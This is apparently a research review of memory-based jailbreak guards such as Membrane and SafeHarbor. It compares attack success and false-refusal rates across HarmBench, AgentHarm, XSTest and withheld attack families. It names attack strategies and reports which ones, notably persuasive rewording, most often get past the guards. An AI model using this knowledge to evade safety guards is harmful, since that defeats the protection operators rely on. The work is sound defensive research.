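The attack strategy comes from a fixed list of eight: direct requests, persuasion, role play, splitting a request into pieces, encoding or translating it, building up to it over several turns, hiding it inside a harmless task, and disguising individual words. A ninth category, "other", covers the rest. A cell's title names the strategy first, so one cell can cover unrelated harms that use the same technique. A cell for an agent also records the action the agent would take, such as sending an email, and a condition under which that action is safe.

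The last row of the table shows how narrow a lesson can be. It nearly repeats the benign request that accompanied this attack during learning. The cell was unlikely to cause problems for a wildlife photographer, but it might for a criminologist with an honest question about ivory markets, and it has no exception for her. A more useful example from Choi and colleagues concerns a prompt that uses a fictional persona to obtain text imitating a copyrighted novel. Its exception covers analysis or criticism that doesn't reproduce the work.

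Membrane learns from pairs of prompts, one harmful and one benign. After the guard has judged them, the language model that manages the store uses the outcome and the retrieved cells to choose an action:

- **Create** a cell if no retrieved cell covers the pattern.
- **Update** a cell that covers the pattern but needs sharper conditions. If an attack got through, the update strengthens the conditions for blocking. If the guard refused the benign prompt, it broadens the conditions for allowing.
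- **Delete** a cell that misled the guard.
- **Skip** the pair if an existing cell already covers it well enough.

The store holds at most 200 cells, and the fixed program that checks new entries rejects any cell within a cosine distance of 0.15 of an existing one. The pairs are hard to obtain in practice because real attacks don't come with a benign counterpart. AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for agents, includes counterparts, but Choi and colleagues had a large language model write them for HarmBench, a test of harmful requests to chatbots. They leave writing counterparts during live use to future work.

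To judge a new query, Membrane embeds it and finds the 15 cells with the most similar text. A language model called the retrieval critic then marks each cell as applying, possibly applying or not applying. The critic is instructed to judge by technique and ignore shared names, dates or addresses. The guard model reads the cells the critic didn't reject, along with the query and a list of forbidden categories, and decides whether to block. If the critic rejects every cell, the guard still receives the two closest.

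In the main tests, Qwen3-8B filled all of these roles and was also the protected model. The store learned from 80 pairs for HarmBench and 32 for AgentHarm, then stayed frozen. The test used the same attack methods as the learning stage, but on different harmful requests. These are the results:

| Attack | HarmBench: attack success | HarmBench: false refusals | AgentHarm: attack success | AgentHarm: false refusals |
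|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PAIR | 16.0% | 4.1% | 44.3% | 7.4% |
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 22.3% | 6.1% | 53.2% | 14.0% |
| TAP | 8.2% | 4.9% | 26.3% | 8.9% |
| ReNeLLM | 0.3% | 4.1% | 11.9% | 9.7% |
| FlipAttack (reversed letters or words) | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.9% | 12.3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (reuses strategies that worked before) | 20.5% | 2.9% | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Without a guard, 77–94% of the HarmBench attacks and at least 96% of the AgentHarm attacks succeeded. Membrane had the highest balanced F1 against each of the six attacks in both tests. Its lead on HarmBench ranged from 0.009 on AutoDAN-Turbo, over a trained classifier called GuardReasoner, to 0.121 on TAP. Its largest lead on AgentHarm was 0.227, on FlipAttack.

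Membrane did best against attacks that obviously alter the text, such as by reversing words. It did worst against persuasion and repeated revision, which produce prompts that read like ordinary requests. More than half of the harmful AgentHarm tasks got through after persuasive rewording. Some competing defenses let fewer through but refused about half or more of the benign tasks.

### Where the false refusals come from

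Choi and colleagues argue that earlier guards with a memory refuse too much because they store only the unsafe side of the boundary. As the memory grows, according to this account, the guard turns away more benign queries that resemble known attacks. Their own build-up experiment supports part of this. They started with a guard that had no store and added one component at a time, with five runs at each step. The figures are averages over the six attacks and the original, undisguised requests:

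| Version of the guard | HarmBench: attack success | HarmBench: false refusals | AgentHarm: attack success | AgentHarm: false refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No store | 52.8% | 4.3% | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| Raw exemplars | 42.4% | 1.9% | 30.3% | 12.7% |
| One-sided cells | 15.5% | 13.7% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| Cells with fields for both sides | 13.7% | 12.2% | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| The same, learned from harmful and benign pairs | 13.2% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 13.2% |
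| The same, with the retrieval critic | 11.2% | 3.9% | 21.7% | 14.0% |

Raw exemplars helped a little against attacks and reduced false refusals in both tests. False refusals rose only when the guard began to store lessons. One-sided cells stopped many more attacks, but they more than tripled false refusals on HarmBench and nearly doubled them on AgentHarm. This makes sense because a stored prompt is one example, whereas a rule against research framings that ask for operational detail applies to every request that seems to fit it, so it catches more attacks and also more honest researchers.

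Adding a field for exceptions had little effect by itself. False refusals fell only when the model that writes the cells had a benign counterpart to draw on when filling in the field. They then returned to about the level of the guard without a store, and most of the protection against attacks remained. Compared with raw exemplars, these paired cells cut attack success by 29 points on HarmBench and raised false refusals by about 2 points. On AgentHarm, they cut attack success by 8 points and raised false refusals by half a point.

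So the experiment supports the paper's remedy better than its diagnosis. It shows that one-sided *lessons* cause false refusals, but not that stored attacks do. The raw exemplars included as many benign prompts as harmful ones, each stored with the guard's verdict, so a store of attacks alone might have caused more false refusals. RAD, an earlier guard with a memory, also fits poorly with the diagnosis. In Choi and colleagues' HarmBench tests, it refused only 2.8–4.4% of benign requests, about as few as Membrane, but it let through more attacks, including 61% of those from AutoDAN-Turbo.

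Neither GuardAgent nor AGrail stores attacks, so their high refusal rates on AgentHarm are weak evidence about guards that do. These rates are the strongest figures on the other side: GuardAgent refused 52–53% of benign tasks, and AGrail refused 27.8–32.4%. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed to enforce an operator's rules by writing code that checks an agent's actions. Its memory contains earlier checking tasks, with the plan and code for each. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory of safety checks, filed under the agent action they apply to.

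The rates also vary a lot between tests. In Luo and colleagues' own test on an agent that operates a computer, AGrail blocked only 4.4% of benign actions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its model. GuardAgent's rate was also high in Liu and colleagues' AgentHarm tests, where it refused 44–59% of benign requests with three other models. But one of those models, GPT-4o, refused 50% with no guard and the same share with GuardAgent.

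SafeHarbor provides better evidence for pairing, because it stores each prohibition with an exemption based on similar benign cases. When Liu and colleagues removed the exemptions, refusals of benign requests rose from 9.1% to 25.0%, while refusals of harmful ones rose only from 89.2% to 94.3%. They also found that a store can grow too large even with exemptions. With two other components switched off, they added attack samples in stages. Benign refusals fell from 19.3% with 250 samples to 8.0% with 1,000, then rose to 14.2% with 1,500 and stayed there with 2,000. The last thousand samples increased refusals of harmful requests by less than a percentage point.

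Membrane's low false refusal rate on HarmBench needs a further check, because the benign requests there were easy. Three of the paper's authors rated 100 of them for how harmful they looked, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.23. XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard are more demanding, since other researchers wrote their benign prompts specifically to resemble harmful ones. The last three guards in this table are trained classifiers:

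| Guard | XSTest: false refusals | OR-Bench-Hard: false refusals | XSTest: harmful prompts blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B without a store | 16.0% | 56.9% | 89.5% |
| Membrane | 9.1% | 33.5% | 89.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 18.7% | 82.0% |
| WildGuard | 1.2% | 73.9% | 91.0% |
| GuardReasoner | 5.6% | 72.2% | 96.5% |

Adding the paired store reduced the same guard's false refusals by more than 40% in both tests without making it more permissive toward plainly harmful requests. Still, Membrane refused a third of the benign OR-Bench-Hard prompts, and all three classifiers made fewer false refusals than it did on XSTest.

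### The model that reads the lessons

A raw exemplar can go straight into a distance calculation. A lesson is useful only if a language model can write it accurately and then apply it to a new case. Choi and colleagues repeated their tests with four other models in place of Qwen3-8B. On HarmBench they scored each guard purely on its own verdicts, so the differences there can't come from how readily the protected model refuses. These are Membrane's error rates, averaged over the six attacks:

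| Model | HarmBench: attack success | HarmBench: false refusals | AgentHarm: attack success | AgentHarm: false refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 7% | 4% | 9% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 4% | 30% | 10% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46% | 5% | 31% | 30% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 34% | 5% | 37% | 38% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 36% | 6% | 58% | 28% |

Halving the size of the Qwen model roughly quadrupled attack success on HarmBench. Factors other than size also matter, because about three times as many attacks succeeded against Nemotron and OLMo as against Qwen3-8B, which is close to them in size.

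The AgentHarm results are more damaging to the paper's main claim. Choi and colleagues emphasize that Membrane refused only 7–14% of benign tasks while rival guards refused 28–85%, but it achieved this only with Qwen3-8B. With the larger Qwen3-32B, it stopped most attacks but refused 35–48% of benign tasks, depending on the attack, while the unguarded agent refused none. The tests don't include each model as a guard without a store, so it's unclear whether the cells caused the refusals or the model was already too strict. Either way, an operator who changes the model has to measure false refusals again.

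Liu and colleagues ran that comparison for SafeHarbor's rules, with five models as judges. The rules made all five more permissive. With GPT-4o, false refusals fell from 42.3% to 12.0%, but attack success rose from 1.4% to 9.1%. Llama Guard, already a trained classifier, changed much less, with false refusals falling from 13.5% to 8.6% and attack success rising from 12.0% to 15.9%. Written exceptions seem to help most when the judge is a general-purpose model that tends to refuse.

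Models also make mistakes when they write lessons. One of the published Membrane cells lists its strategy as "persuasion", although the attack it describes also uses role play. Another has a harm category that isn't on the guard's list. Choi and colleagues point out that a wrong category doesn't change which cells the search finds, because the search compares the whole text of each cell. A wrong condition for blocking or allowing would matter more, because the guard reads it every time the cell is retrieved.

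The other drawback is speed. Membrane took an average of 12.9 seconds per query on HarmBench and 14.6 seconds on AgentHarm, whereas kNNGuard took 47 milliseconds per prompt in its own tests. The hardware differed, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than two hundred times. Most of the delay comes from the retrieval critic. Without it, Membrane took 2.3 seconds on HarmBench and 2.4 on AgentHarm, and its balanced F1 fell only from 0.934 to 0.917 and from 0.822 to 0.786, respectively. The faster version is probably better for a chatbot whose users expect an immediate answer. SafeHarbor averaged 0.31 seconds, partly because the most clearly benign queries skip the language model's judgment.

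## Does a store stop kinds of attack it has never seen?

Most of the results so far come from tests in which the store already held examples of the attacks it faced. Attack families missing from the store are a harder test, and the best evidence on them, from Membrane, is mixed. On harmful requests to chatbots, Membrane stopped most attacks of kinds it had never stored. On harmful tasks for agents, lessons from other attacks seem to have helped it little or not at all. New kinds of harm are a separate problem, which the main experiments on stores didn't test.

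### Why whole families have to be withheld

The usual way to test a guard is to shuffle a collection of labeled inputs, build the guard from most of them and test it on the rest. Suppose an operator has 100 attacks, 25 from each of four families, and puts a random 80 in the store and uses the other 20 for testing. Even if all 20 came from one family, five attacks from that family would still be in the store. Every test attack therefore has at least five relatives there, and some may share whole sentences with it.

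To learn about unfamiliar families, the operator has to take out all 25 attacks of one family, build the store from the other 75 and test it on the missing family. Repeating this for each family might give results like these invented ones:

| Family | Blocked when the store holds relatives | Blocked when the whole family is missing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sonnets | 24 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Role play | 24 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
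| Translation | 23 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Reversed letters | 25 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Total | 96% | 28% |

The 96% figure is a fair forecast only while attackers keep using the same four families. It depends on new inputs coming from the same distribution as the stored ones, which is also the assumption that limits Cover and Hart's guarantee. For a fifth family, the right-hand column is a better guide, but its values vary so much that their average of 28% could be far off.

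Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, tested a trained classifier on both familiar and unseen types of attack. When the prompts were split randomly into training and test sets, the classifier judged every test prompt correctly, but about 70% of those prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When Akhi withheld three types of attack from training, accuracy fell to 75.5%. Calling every input an attack would have scored 66%. The classifier caught 88% of the attacks that split an instruction into pieces but only 18% of those that encoded it, for example by reversing the text. A random split would probably overstate a store's accuracy on new types of attack at least as much, because a store detects attacks by their resemblance to past examples.

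Withholding a family of attacks may not be enough to test a store on new kinds of attack if all the attacks come from the same source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on the hidden states of language models, using 18 datasets of harmful and benign prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary shuffling and 0.912 when Fomin withheld each dataset in turn. Across four models, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.165. Eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely benign, so a classifier could often get the label right by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. A store that holds one lab's attacks and one company's emails could likewise separate prompts by source instead of by whether they are attacks.

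The result also depends on where the tester draws the line between families. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) withheld five types of jailbreak, one at a time, from a classifier's training data. Three of the types were variations on granting the model special privileges, so when one was withheld, two similar types remained. The classifier missed at most 4% of these attacks. It missed 8% of the appeals to ethics, which Hawkins and colleagues consider the most distinct type. Even that figure may be too low. A model assigned most of the type labels with just over 80% accuracy, so some attacks of each withheld type probably stayed in the training data under another label.

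A trained detector did better still in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026). It caught 99.98% of attacks from families withheld from its training and flagged no benign prompts. But its training may have carried over so well because all the attacks in that test tried to make a chatbot reveal its operator's hidden instructions.

### Fixed examples against a new attack

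Before building their retrieval method, Chen and colleagues tested whether a fixed set of examples would protect a model from an attack that wasn't among them. They used In-Context Defense, which puts the same few harmful requests, each with a refusal, in front of every query. One version used plainly worded requests. The other used requests disguised with ReNeLLM. Both faced Skeleton Key, with these attack success rates:

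| Examples in the prompt | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 52.0% | 42.9% | 65.3% | 53.4% |
| Plain requests | 32.6% | 48.0% | 41.2% | 40.6% |
| ReNeLLM requests | 38.8% | 40.8% | 48.0% | 42.5% |

The examples helped somewhat on average, but the disguised ones were no better than the plain ones, and on Qwen neither kind made much difference. In a later test, Chen and colleagues also tried Self-Reminder, a written reminder to answer responsibly that contains no examples, and it reduced the average to 39.5%. Against Skeleton Key, examples of refusing other attacks therefore helped about as much as a general instruction to be careful. Once the store held examples of Skeleton Key itself, the rate fell to 20.4%.

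Chen and colleagues conclude that fixed examples generalize poorly to new attacks. That is true of Skeleton Key, but fixed examples did better in their other tests. Without an example of either attack, the plain version cut the average success rate of ReNeLLM from 58.3% to 20.3% and that of translation into Marathi from 13.3% to 1.7%.

A fixed set is also a weaker defense than a store, which can choose examples to suit each query. Four other attacks show what this choice adds, since the store held no examples of them, only plainly worded harmful requests:

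| Attack | No defense | Fixed examples | Examples chosen from the store |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG-T | 34.9% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| ICA | 45.4% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
| PAIR | 33.3% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| TAP | 29.8% | 17.9% | 10.1% |

The fixed examples account for most of the improvement in each row, and choosing examples from the store instead always reduced the rate further. This extra benefit probably comes from matching the subject of the request, because the store had nothing that matched the technique. The benefit was smallest for PAIR, whose repeated revisions can move a request's wording far from the original. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less effective against highly novel attacks that the store doesn't represent well.

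### Lessons carried from one attack to another

Membrane stores lessons about techniques, so it should have a better chance than a store of plain requests. To test this, Choi and colleagues filled an empty store with lessons from one attack method, froze it and tested it against the other methods. They did this for each of their six methods. The table gives the average balanced F1, with the guard that had no store, from their build-up experiment, for comparison:

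| Test | Lessons from the same attack | Lessons from a different attack | Share kept | No store |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench (chatbots) | 0.928 | 0.808 | 87% | 0.605 |
| AgentHarm (agents) | 0.790 | 0.695 | 88% | 0.715 |

Choi and colleagues emphasize the share of its score that the guard keeps when the lessons come from a different attack, but that score includes what the guard could do without a store. On HarmBench, lessons from the same attack raised balanced F1 by 0.323 over the guard without a store, and lessons from a different attack raised it by 0.203, or 63% as much. On AgentHarm, the guard kept 88% of its score with lessons from a different attack, but it scored slightly lower than the guard without a store, so almost none of the benefit may have carried over. These comparisons are rough because the average for the guard without a store also includes undisguised requests,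 which are presumably easier to judge.

The weakest results involved PAP, which rewrites requests using a catalog of 40 persuasion techniques. On HarmBench, a store built from FlipAttack did poorly against PAP, which is unsurprising because a lesson about reversed text is little help against a polite appeal to authority. On AgentHarm, lessons from every other attack did poorly against PAP. This is partly because PAP is hard to stop even when the store includes examples of it. With all six attacks in the store, 53% of PAP's AgentHarm tasks still got through.

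It is also unclear why the lessons transferred so well on HarmBench. The guard may have recognized a shared technique, as Choi and colleagues intend, or reading any description of a disguised attack may have made it more suspicious of disguises in general. The guard is always given such a description, even when the retrieval critic has rejected every lesson. In a separate test, the first seven pairs of prompts raised balanced F1 by about 0.20, out of an eventual gain of 0.326, which fits either explanation. Giving the guard a general warning about disguised requests, but no stored lessons, would help distinguish the two explanations.

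### When the unfamiliar attack keeps coming

In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues simulated a new attack appearing after a guard is in service. They withheld one of the six attacks and built a small store from the other five, using 28 harmful prompts and their benign counterparts for HarmBench and eight of each for AgentHarm. Then they sent the guard a stream of inputs that used the withheld attack, mixed with benign ones. The stream contained 320 of each kind for HarmBench and 176 of each for AgentHarm, and no request appeared twice.

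One copy of the store stayed frozen. The other learned online, after the guard had judged each input, so the guard never judged an input it had already learned from. This copy learned from a second model's reviews of the verdicts. The second model came from a different family and did not see the correct labels. On HarmBench, replacing its reviews with the correct labels changed the final balanced F1 by at most 0.016 for any attack.

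Choi and colleagues repeated the streams in 15 random orders for HarmBench and eight for AgentHarm. In each cell below, the first figure is for the frozen store and the second is for the online store in the last part of the stream:

| Withheld attack | HarmBench: attack success | HarmBench: false refusals | AgentHarm: attack success | AgentHarm: false refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PAIR | 17.2% → 16.4% | 5.0% → 5.1% | 42.0% → 23.2% | 4.0% → 10.7% |
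| PAP | 46.6% → 27.0% | 2.5% → 5.4% | 73.9% → 34.5% | 5.1% → 17.0% |
| TAP | 15.9% → 8.0% | 2.8% → 4.5% | 27.8% → 14.3% | 9.1% → 15.1% |
| ReNeLLM | 13.4% → 3.2% | 2.8% → 3.6% | 31.2% → 1.8% | 7.4% → 13.0% |
| FlipAttack | 15.0% → 0.7% | 5.0% → 4.8% | 33.0% → 6.5% | 8.0% → 17.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 32.8% → 20.7% | 2.5% → 3.8% | 53.4% → 39.9% | 4.5% → 9.4% |

Only the figures for the frozen store measure protection against a new kind of attack. By the end of a stream, the online store has learned from hundreds of inputs, so the attack is no longer new to it.

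On HarmBench, the frozen store let through an average of 23% of the attacks, compared with 87% for the unguarded model, and refused few benign requests. Its average balanced F1 was 0.848, compared with 0.605 for the guard without a store. On AgentHarm, its average was 0.688, again slightly below that of the guard without a store. The frozen store let through about 44% of AgentHarm attacks and refused 6% of benign tasks, while the guard without a store let through 36% and refused 14%. So the lessons from other attacks may mainly have made the guard more lenient, although eight pairs of prompts are not much to learn from.

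Persuasion was again the hardest case. Nearly half of the PAP attacks on HarmBench and almost three-quarters of those on AgentHarm got past the frozen store. Online learning helped most against these attacks, raising balanced F1 by 0.134 on HarmBench and 0.322 on AgentHarm. It made almost no difference against PAIR on HarmBench.

The improvement came with more refusals of benign requests, especially for users of agents. False refusals on AgentHarm rose from about 6% to 14% on average and more than tripled in the PAP stream. Balanced F1 still improved, but an operator whose users are nearly all harmless might not accept the extra refusals. Guards that Choi and colleagues fine-tuned on the same five attacks stopped more of the withheld attacks but also refused more benign requests.

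False refusals could rise further in live use, where attacks may not come with benign counterparts to learn from, as every attack in these streams did. In Akhi's experiment, adding 24 attacks of the withheld types to the training data raised the classifier's detection of attacks in unfamiliar encodings from 23% to 96%. But its accuracy on harmless prompts in such encodings fell from 92% to 9%, because the training data contained no benign examples of that kind.

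Two features of the streams may have inflated Membrane's results. The same large language model generated all six attacks, so a withheld attack may have been worded like those in the store. All six are also published methods, so the guard model's training data may have included descriptions of them.

### Are new attacks mostly old techniques in new combinations?

Choi and colleagues expect lessons to transfer because they believe new jailbreaks mostly recombine a limited set of techniques. They cite an analysis in which Dabas and colleagues reconstructed each unseen attack by combining a few skills from a longer list of earlier adversarial skills.

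An attacker might ask an AI system to play an unscrupulous character and provide forged receipts, with the request written as a sonnet and translated into Marathi. The prompt could be unlike anything in a store of raw attacks, yet it uses three techniques that a store might already describe separately. Membrane's fixed list of eight attack strategies depends on the idea that new attacks combine known techniques. If that is right, the number of lessons a store needs should level off even as the number of attacks keeps growing.

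A fair test of the hypothesis would fix the list of techniques on some date and then use it to describe attacks that appeared later. If those attacks kept requiring new entries, or if the old entries described them less and less well, the hypothesis would be wrong. The test would also need benign prompts, because a long or vague enough list can describe almost any text, and a list that describes ordinary requests as well as jailbreaks wouldn't help a guard tell them apart.

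Membrane's "other" category can also be used to test the hypothesis over time, since Choi and colleagues treat a pattern that recurs there as a candidate for a new strategy. A growing share of attacks in that category would count against the hypothesis. A stable share would be weaker evidence for it, because a category as broad as "persuasion" can include many new kinds of attack.

Even if the hypothesis is true, a guard has to recognize a familiar technique in an unfamiliar prompt, and Membrane's results with persuasion show that this can be hard. Choi and colleagues describe TAP as producing increasingly persuasive rewrites, so the store probably held lessons about persuasion when PAP was the withheld attack. Nearly half of the PAP attacks on HarmBench still got through. PAP's catalog of 40 ways to persuade may be too varied for lessons drawn from a few of them to cover the rest.

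Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery suggest in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism inside a model. They extracted a vector from a model's hidden states for one class of jailbreaks and used it to weaken others with quite different meanings. This result is compatible with the recombination hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because two attacks can have the same effect on a model without sharing a technique. A store that compares only text embeddings may miss what the attacks have in common, but a guard that compares hidden states, such as kNNGuard, might have a better chance of detecting it.

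Ming and colleagues expect much less of stores. They think a store can't hold an attack until somebody encounters it, and that it generalizes weakly even to variants of the attacks it holds. But they tested no stores, only Sangfor's guard, eight static trained guards, and AdaptiveGuard, which adapts through further training.

Results from other groups contradict the claim about variants. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, for instance, a store of essences stopped variants of its attacks as well as the originals. The claim that an attack must be encountered first is true of the particular attack, but Membrane stopped most attacks on HarmBench whose method it had never stored. The results on AgentHarm and Skeleton Key are closer to what Ming and colleagues would predict.

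New attacks that resemble old ones may be easier for a store to stop but harder for an operator to recognize as new. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tested eleven withheld attack methods and found that those closest to a known source were the hardest to identify as unfamiliar.

### Harms the store knows nothing about

All of these experiments concern new forms of attack. Choi and colleagues tested requests that were not in the store, but they divided the collection request by request, so broad categories such as cybercrime and disinformation could appear in both the store and the tests. Chen and colleagues withheld attack techniques from their store, but not kinds of harm. Neither experiment shows how well a store works on new content, such as a plain question about how to size bets at baccarat when nothing in the store concerns gambling.

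A store will probably do badly on such a question, because the question doesn't resemble a jailbreak and lessons about persuasion or role play don't apply to it. The recombination hypothesis gives no reason to expect better, since it is about techniques.

Ming and colleagues' results for Sangfor's trained guard suggest that training on one kind of harm does little to help a guard detect another. The guard's ordinary F1 on gambling requests was 52% at first and only 60% after three updates, two of which added other new categories of harm. The update for gambling itself raised it to 99%. A store might behave differently, but it would have the same difficulty, because whether advice on betting is forbidden depends on the operator's rules, and a collection of attacks on other subjects doesn't contain those rules.

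An operator might be able to close such a gap without stored attacks. Membrane's guard also reads a list of forbidden categories, so adding gambling to that list could alone make it refuse the question about baccarat. The guard might then also refuse harmless questions, such as how casinos catch cheats. Researchers could test this by adding the category, leaving the store unchanged and trying the guard on harmful and harmless questions about gambling.

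## Is it better to store attacks or to train on them?

An operator who has examples of a new attack can store them or train a guard on them. In the closest comparisons so far, trained guards stopped more attacks. Results on false refusals are mixed and seem to depend heavily on the training data. For agents, researchers trained the protected model itself instead of a separate guard. Retrieving stored examples stopped more attacks than this training did on most models, and using both generally worked best.

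### Five responses to a new jailbreak

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *Rapid Response*. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, measures how well a defense blocks an attack after seeing a few examples of it. It uses six attack methods, including PAIR, ReNeLLM and Skeleton Key. The benchmark then tests each defense on new prompts made with the same methods and on altered variants. For instance, some examples hide a request with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, while the variants use Morse code.

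A language model first imitated the observed jailbreaks, producing up to 1,000 similar prompts per method that aimed at other harms. Peng and colleagues then tested five defenses that drew on this larger collection:

- **Text patterns:** a language model writes patterns that match the jailbreaks, and the guard blocks any input that fits one.
- **Fine-tuned guard:** the jailbreaks and an equal number of benign prompts serve as further training data for Llama Guard 2, a classifier with 8 billion parameters.
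- **Embedding classifier:** a simple statistical model learns to separate the embeddings of jailbreaks from those of benign prompts.
- **Retrieved examples:** the guard finds the five stored jailbreaks most similar to the input and adds them to Llama Guard 2's prompt.
- **Defensive suffix:** a language model writes a reminder about safety, which the system appends to the user's prompt.

The fine-tuned guard and the guard with retrieved examples used the same classifier and the same jailbreaks, so they give the most direct comparison of training and storage. Fine-tuning did better. With one observed example of each attack method, it cut attack success by 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on the variants. It also raised false refusals the least of the five defenses.

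Text patterns worked well on familiar attacks but lost much of their advantage on the variants, where the embedding classifier also did considerably worse. Retrieved examples held up better than either, but the fine-tuned guard still stopped more attacks.

However, the fine-tuned guard had some advantages. After training it, Peng and colleagues adjusted its threshold to restore its original refusal rate. Its benign training prompts and the prompts for the false refusal test both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They acknowledge that this shared source probably explains part of the good result. The retrieval guard stored only jailbreaks, so it had no benign examples to compare with the input.

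Llama Guard 2 may also have been poor at using retrieved examples. *Class-RAG* (2024) describes a content moderation system that trains its classifier to use examples retrieved from a store of both harmful and benign content. In the paper's tests, the system classified content better than an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned in the usual way.

The fine-tuned guard let through an average of 12% of familiar attacks and variants combined when it was trained without the imitations, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained with the full set. An operator who trains on only the few prompts that testers report should therefore expect a weaker guard.

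### The same examples in a store and in weights

Choi and colleagues ran a closer comparison by training two guards on the same prompts used to build Membrane's store. One was Qwen3-8B, which Membrane also uses, and the other was the classifier Llama Guard 3. They trained both with LoRA for three passes over the data and repeated the training with three random seeds.

The main test used Membrane's HarmBench streams, each with one of the six attacks withheld. The trained guards learned from the other five attacks and then stayed frozen. These are their balanced F1 scores beside those of Membrane's frozen and online stores:

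| Withheld attack | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, frozen | Membrane, frozen | Membrane, online |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PAIR | 0.897 | 0.885 | 0.889 |
| PAP | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.824 |
| TAP | 0.886 | 0.901 | 0.937 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.888 | 0.916 | 0.966 |
| FlipAttack | 0.886 | 0.897 | 0.972 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.889 | 0.796 | 0.869 |
| Average | 0.889 | 0.848 | 0.909 |

The averages conceal a large difference in the kinds of mistakes the guards made:

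| Guard | Average attack success | False refusals, lowest to highest |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, frozen | 0.9% | 17.5–20.4% |
| Membrane, frozen | 23% | 2.5–5.0% |
| Membrane, online | 12.7% | 3.6–5.4% |

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them attacks. At these average rates, the fine-tuned guard would let through about one attack and refuse roughly 1,900 of the 9,900 benign requests. The online store would let through about 13 attacks and refuse around 450 benign requests. The two guards have similar balanced F1 scores, but an operator would probably strongly prefer one of them. An operator might accept the fine-tuned guard's extra refusals if a single successful attack could be catastrophic, but probably couldn't accept them in a general chatbot.

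Fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 had a higher balanced F1, 0.920. It let through 0.2% of attacks and refused 8.5–18.6% of benign requests. However, it was tested on different attack prompts, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others.

There is less evidence about attacks that the guards had trained on. In the test with these familiar attacks, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B refused between 0.3% and 12.5% of benign prompts, compared with 2.9–6.1% for Membrane in its main test. Choi and colleagues don't report how many of the familiar attacks the fine-tuned guards stopped. But they say the two methods rank differently on familiar and withheld attacks, which suggests that training did better on the familiar ones.

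They also tried the trained guards on XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, the two outside collections of benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. Here "familiar" means that the guard had trained for an attack it would face, and "withheld" means that it had trained on the other five:

| Guard | XSTest: false refusals | OR-Bench-Hard: false refusals | XSTest: harmful prompts blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, no store or further training | 16.0% | 56.9% | 89.5% |
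| Qwen3-8B with Membrane's store | 9.1% | 33.5% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained (familiar) | 26.9% | 65.0% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained (withheld) | 52.5% | 94.1% | 99.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, no further training | 2.8% | 18.7% | 82.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, trained (familiar) | 4.4% | 30.4% | 92.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, trained (withheld) | 23.0% | 85.1% | 97.6% |

For Qwen3-8B, the store reduced false refusals and training increased them. The versions trained on the other five attacks refused more than half of the benign XSTest prompts and nearly all of those in OR-Bench-Hard. Their false refusal rate on HarmBench was about 20%, so measuring only on HarmBench would have understated the problem.

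When trained for familiar attacks, Llama Guard 3 had fewer false refusals than Membrane in both collections and blocked more harmful prompts. Training can therefore do better than a store on both kinds of error, at least with a model that is already a good classifier before that training.

The choice of training attacks also made a large difference. Among the Qwen3-8B guards trained for familiar attacks, false refusals on XSTest ranged from 3.2% to 38.3%. According to Choi and colleagues, this spread follows how heavily the training attacks altered the requests' style.

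### How fair was the comparison?

The online store had an advantage because it learned from the withheld attack during the test and the trained guards didn't. When both were frozen, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 0.889 and Membrane scored 0.848. Most of that gap comes from PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo. On TAP, ReNeLLM and FlipAttack, the frozen store scored slightly higher than the trained guard. A fairer test of online learning would also retrain the guard at intervals on the incoming attack.

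The thresholds may matter even more. Choi and colleagues argue that training made Qwen3-8B stricter in general and didn't teach it to recognize the withheld attack. The model's nearly identical scores on all six attacks support this. But an operator can often make a strict guard more lenient by changing its threshold, as Peng and colleagues did after training theirs. The Membrane paper reports no such adjustment and gives no AUROC for the trained guards, so it's unclear whether training made Qwen3-8B worse at telling harmful requests from benign ones or only left it with a poor threshold.

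The trained guards also had little data. The stores in Membrane's withheld-attack test started with 28 harmful prompts and their benign counterparts, whereas Peng and colleagues used 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and imitations. Membrane also expanded those 28 prompts and their counterparts into general lessons, and the trained guards had no comparable step.

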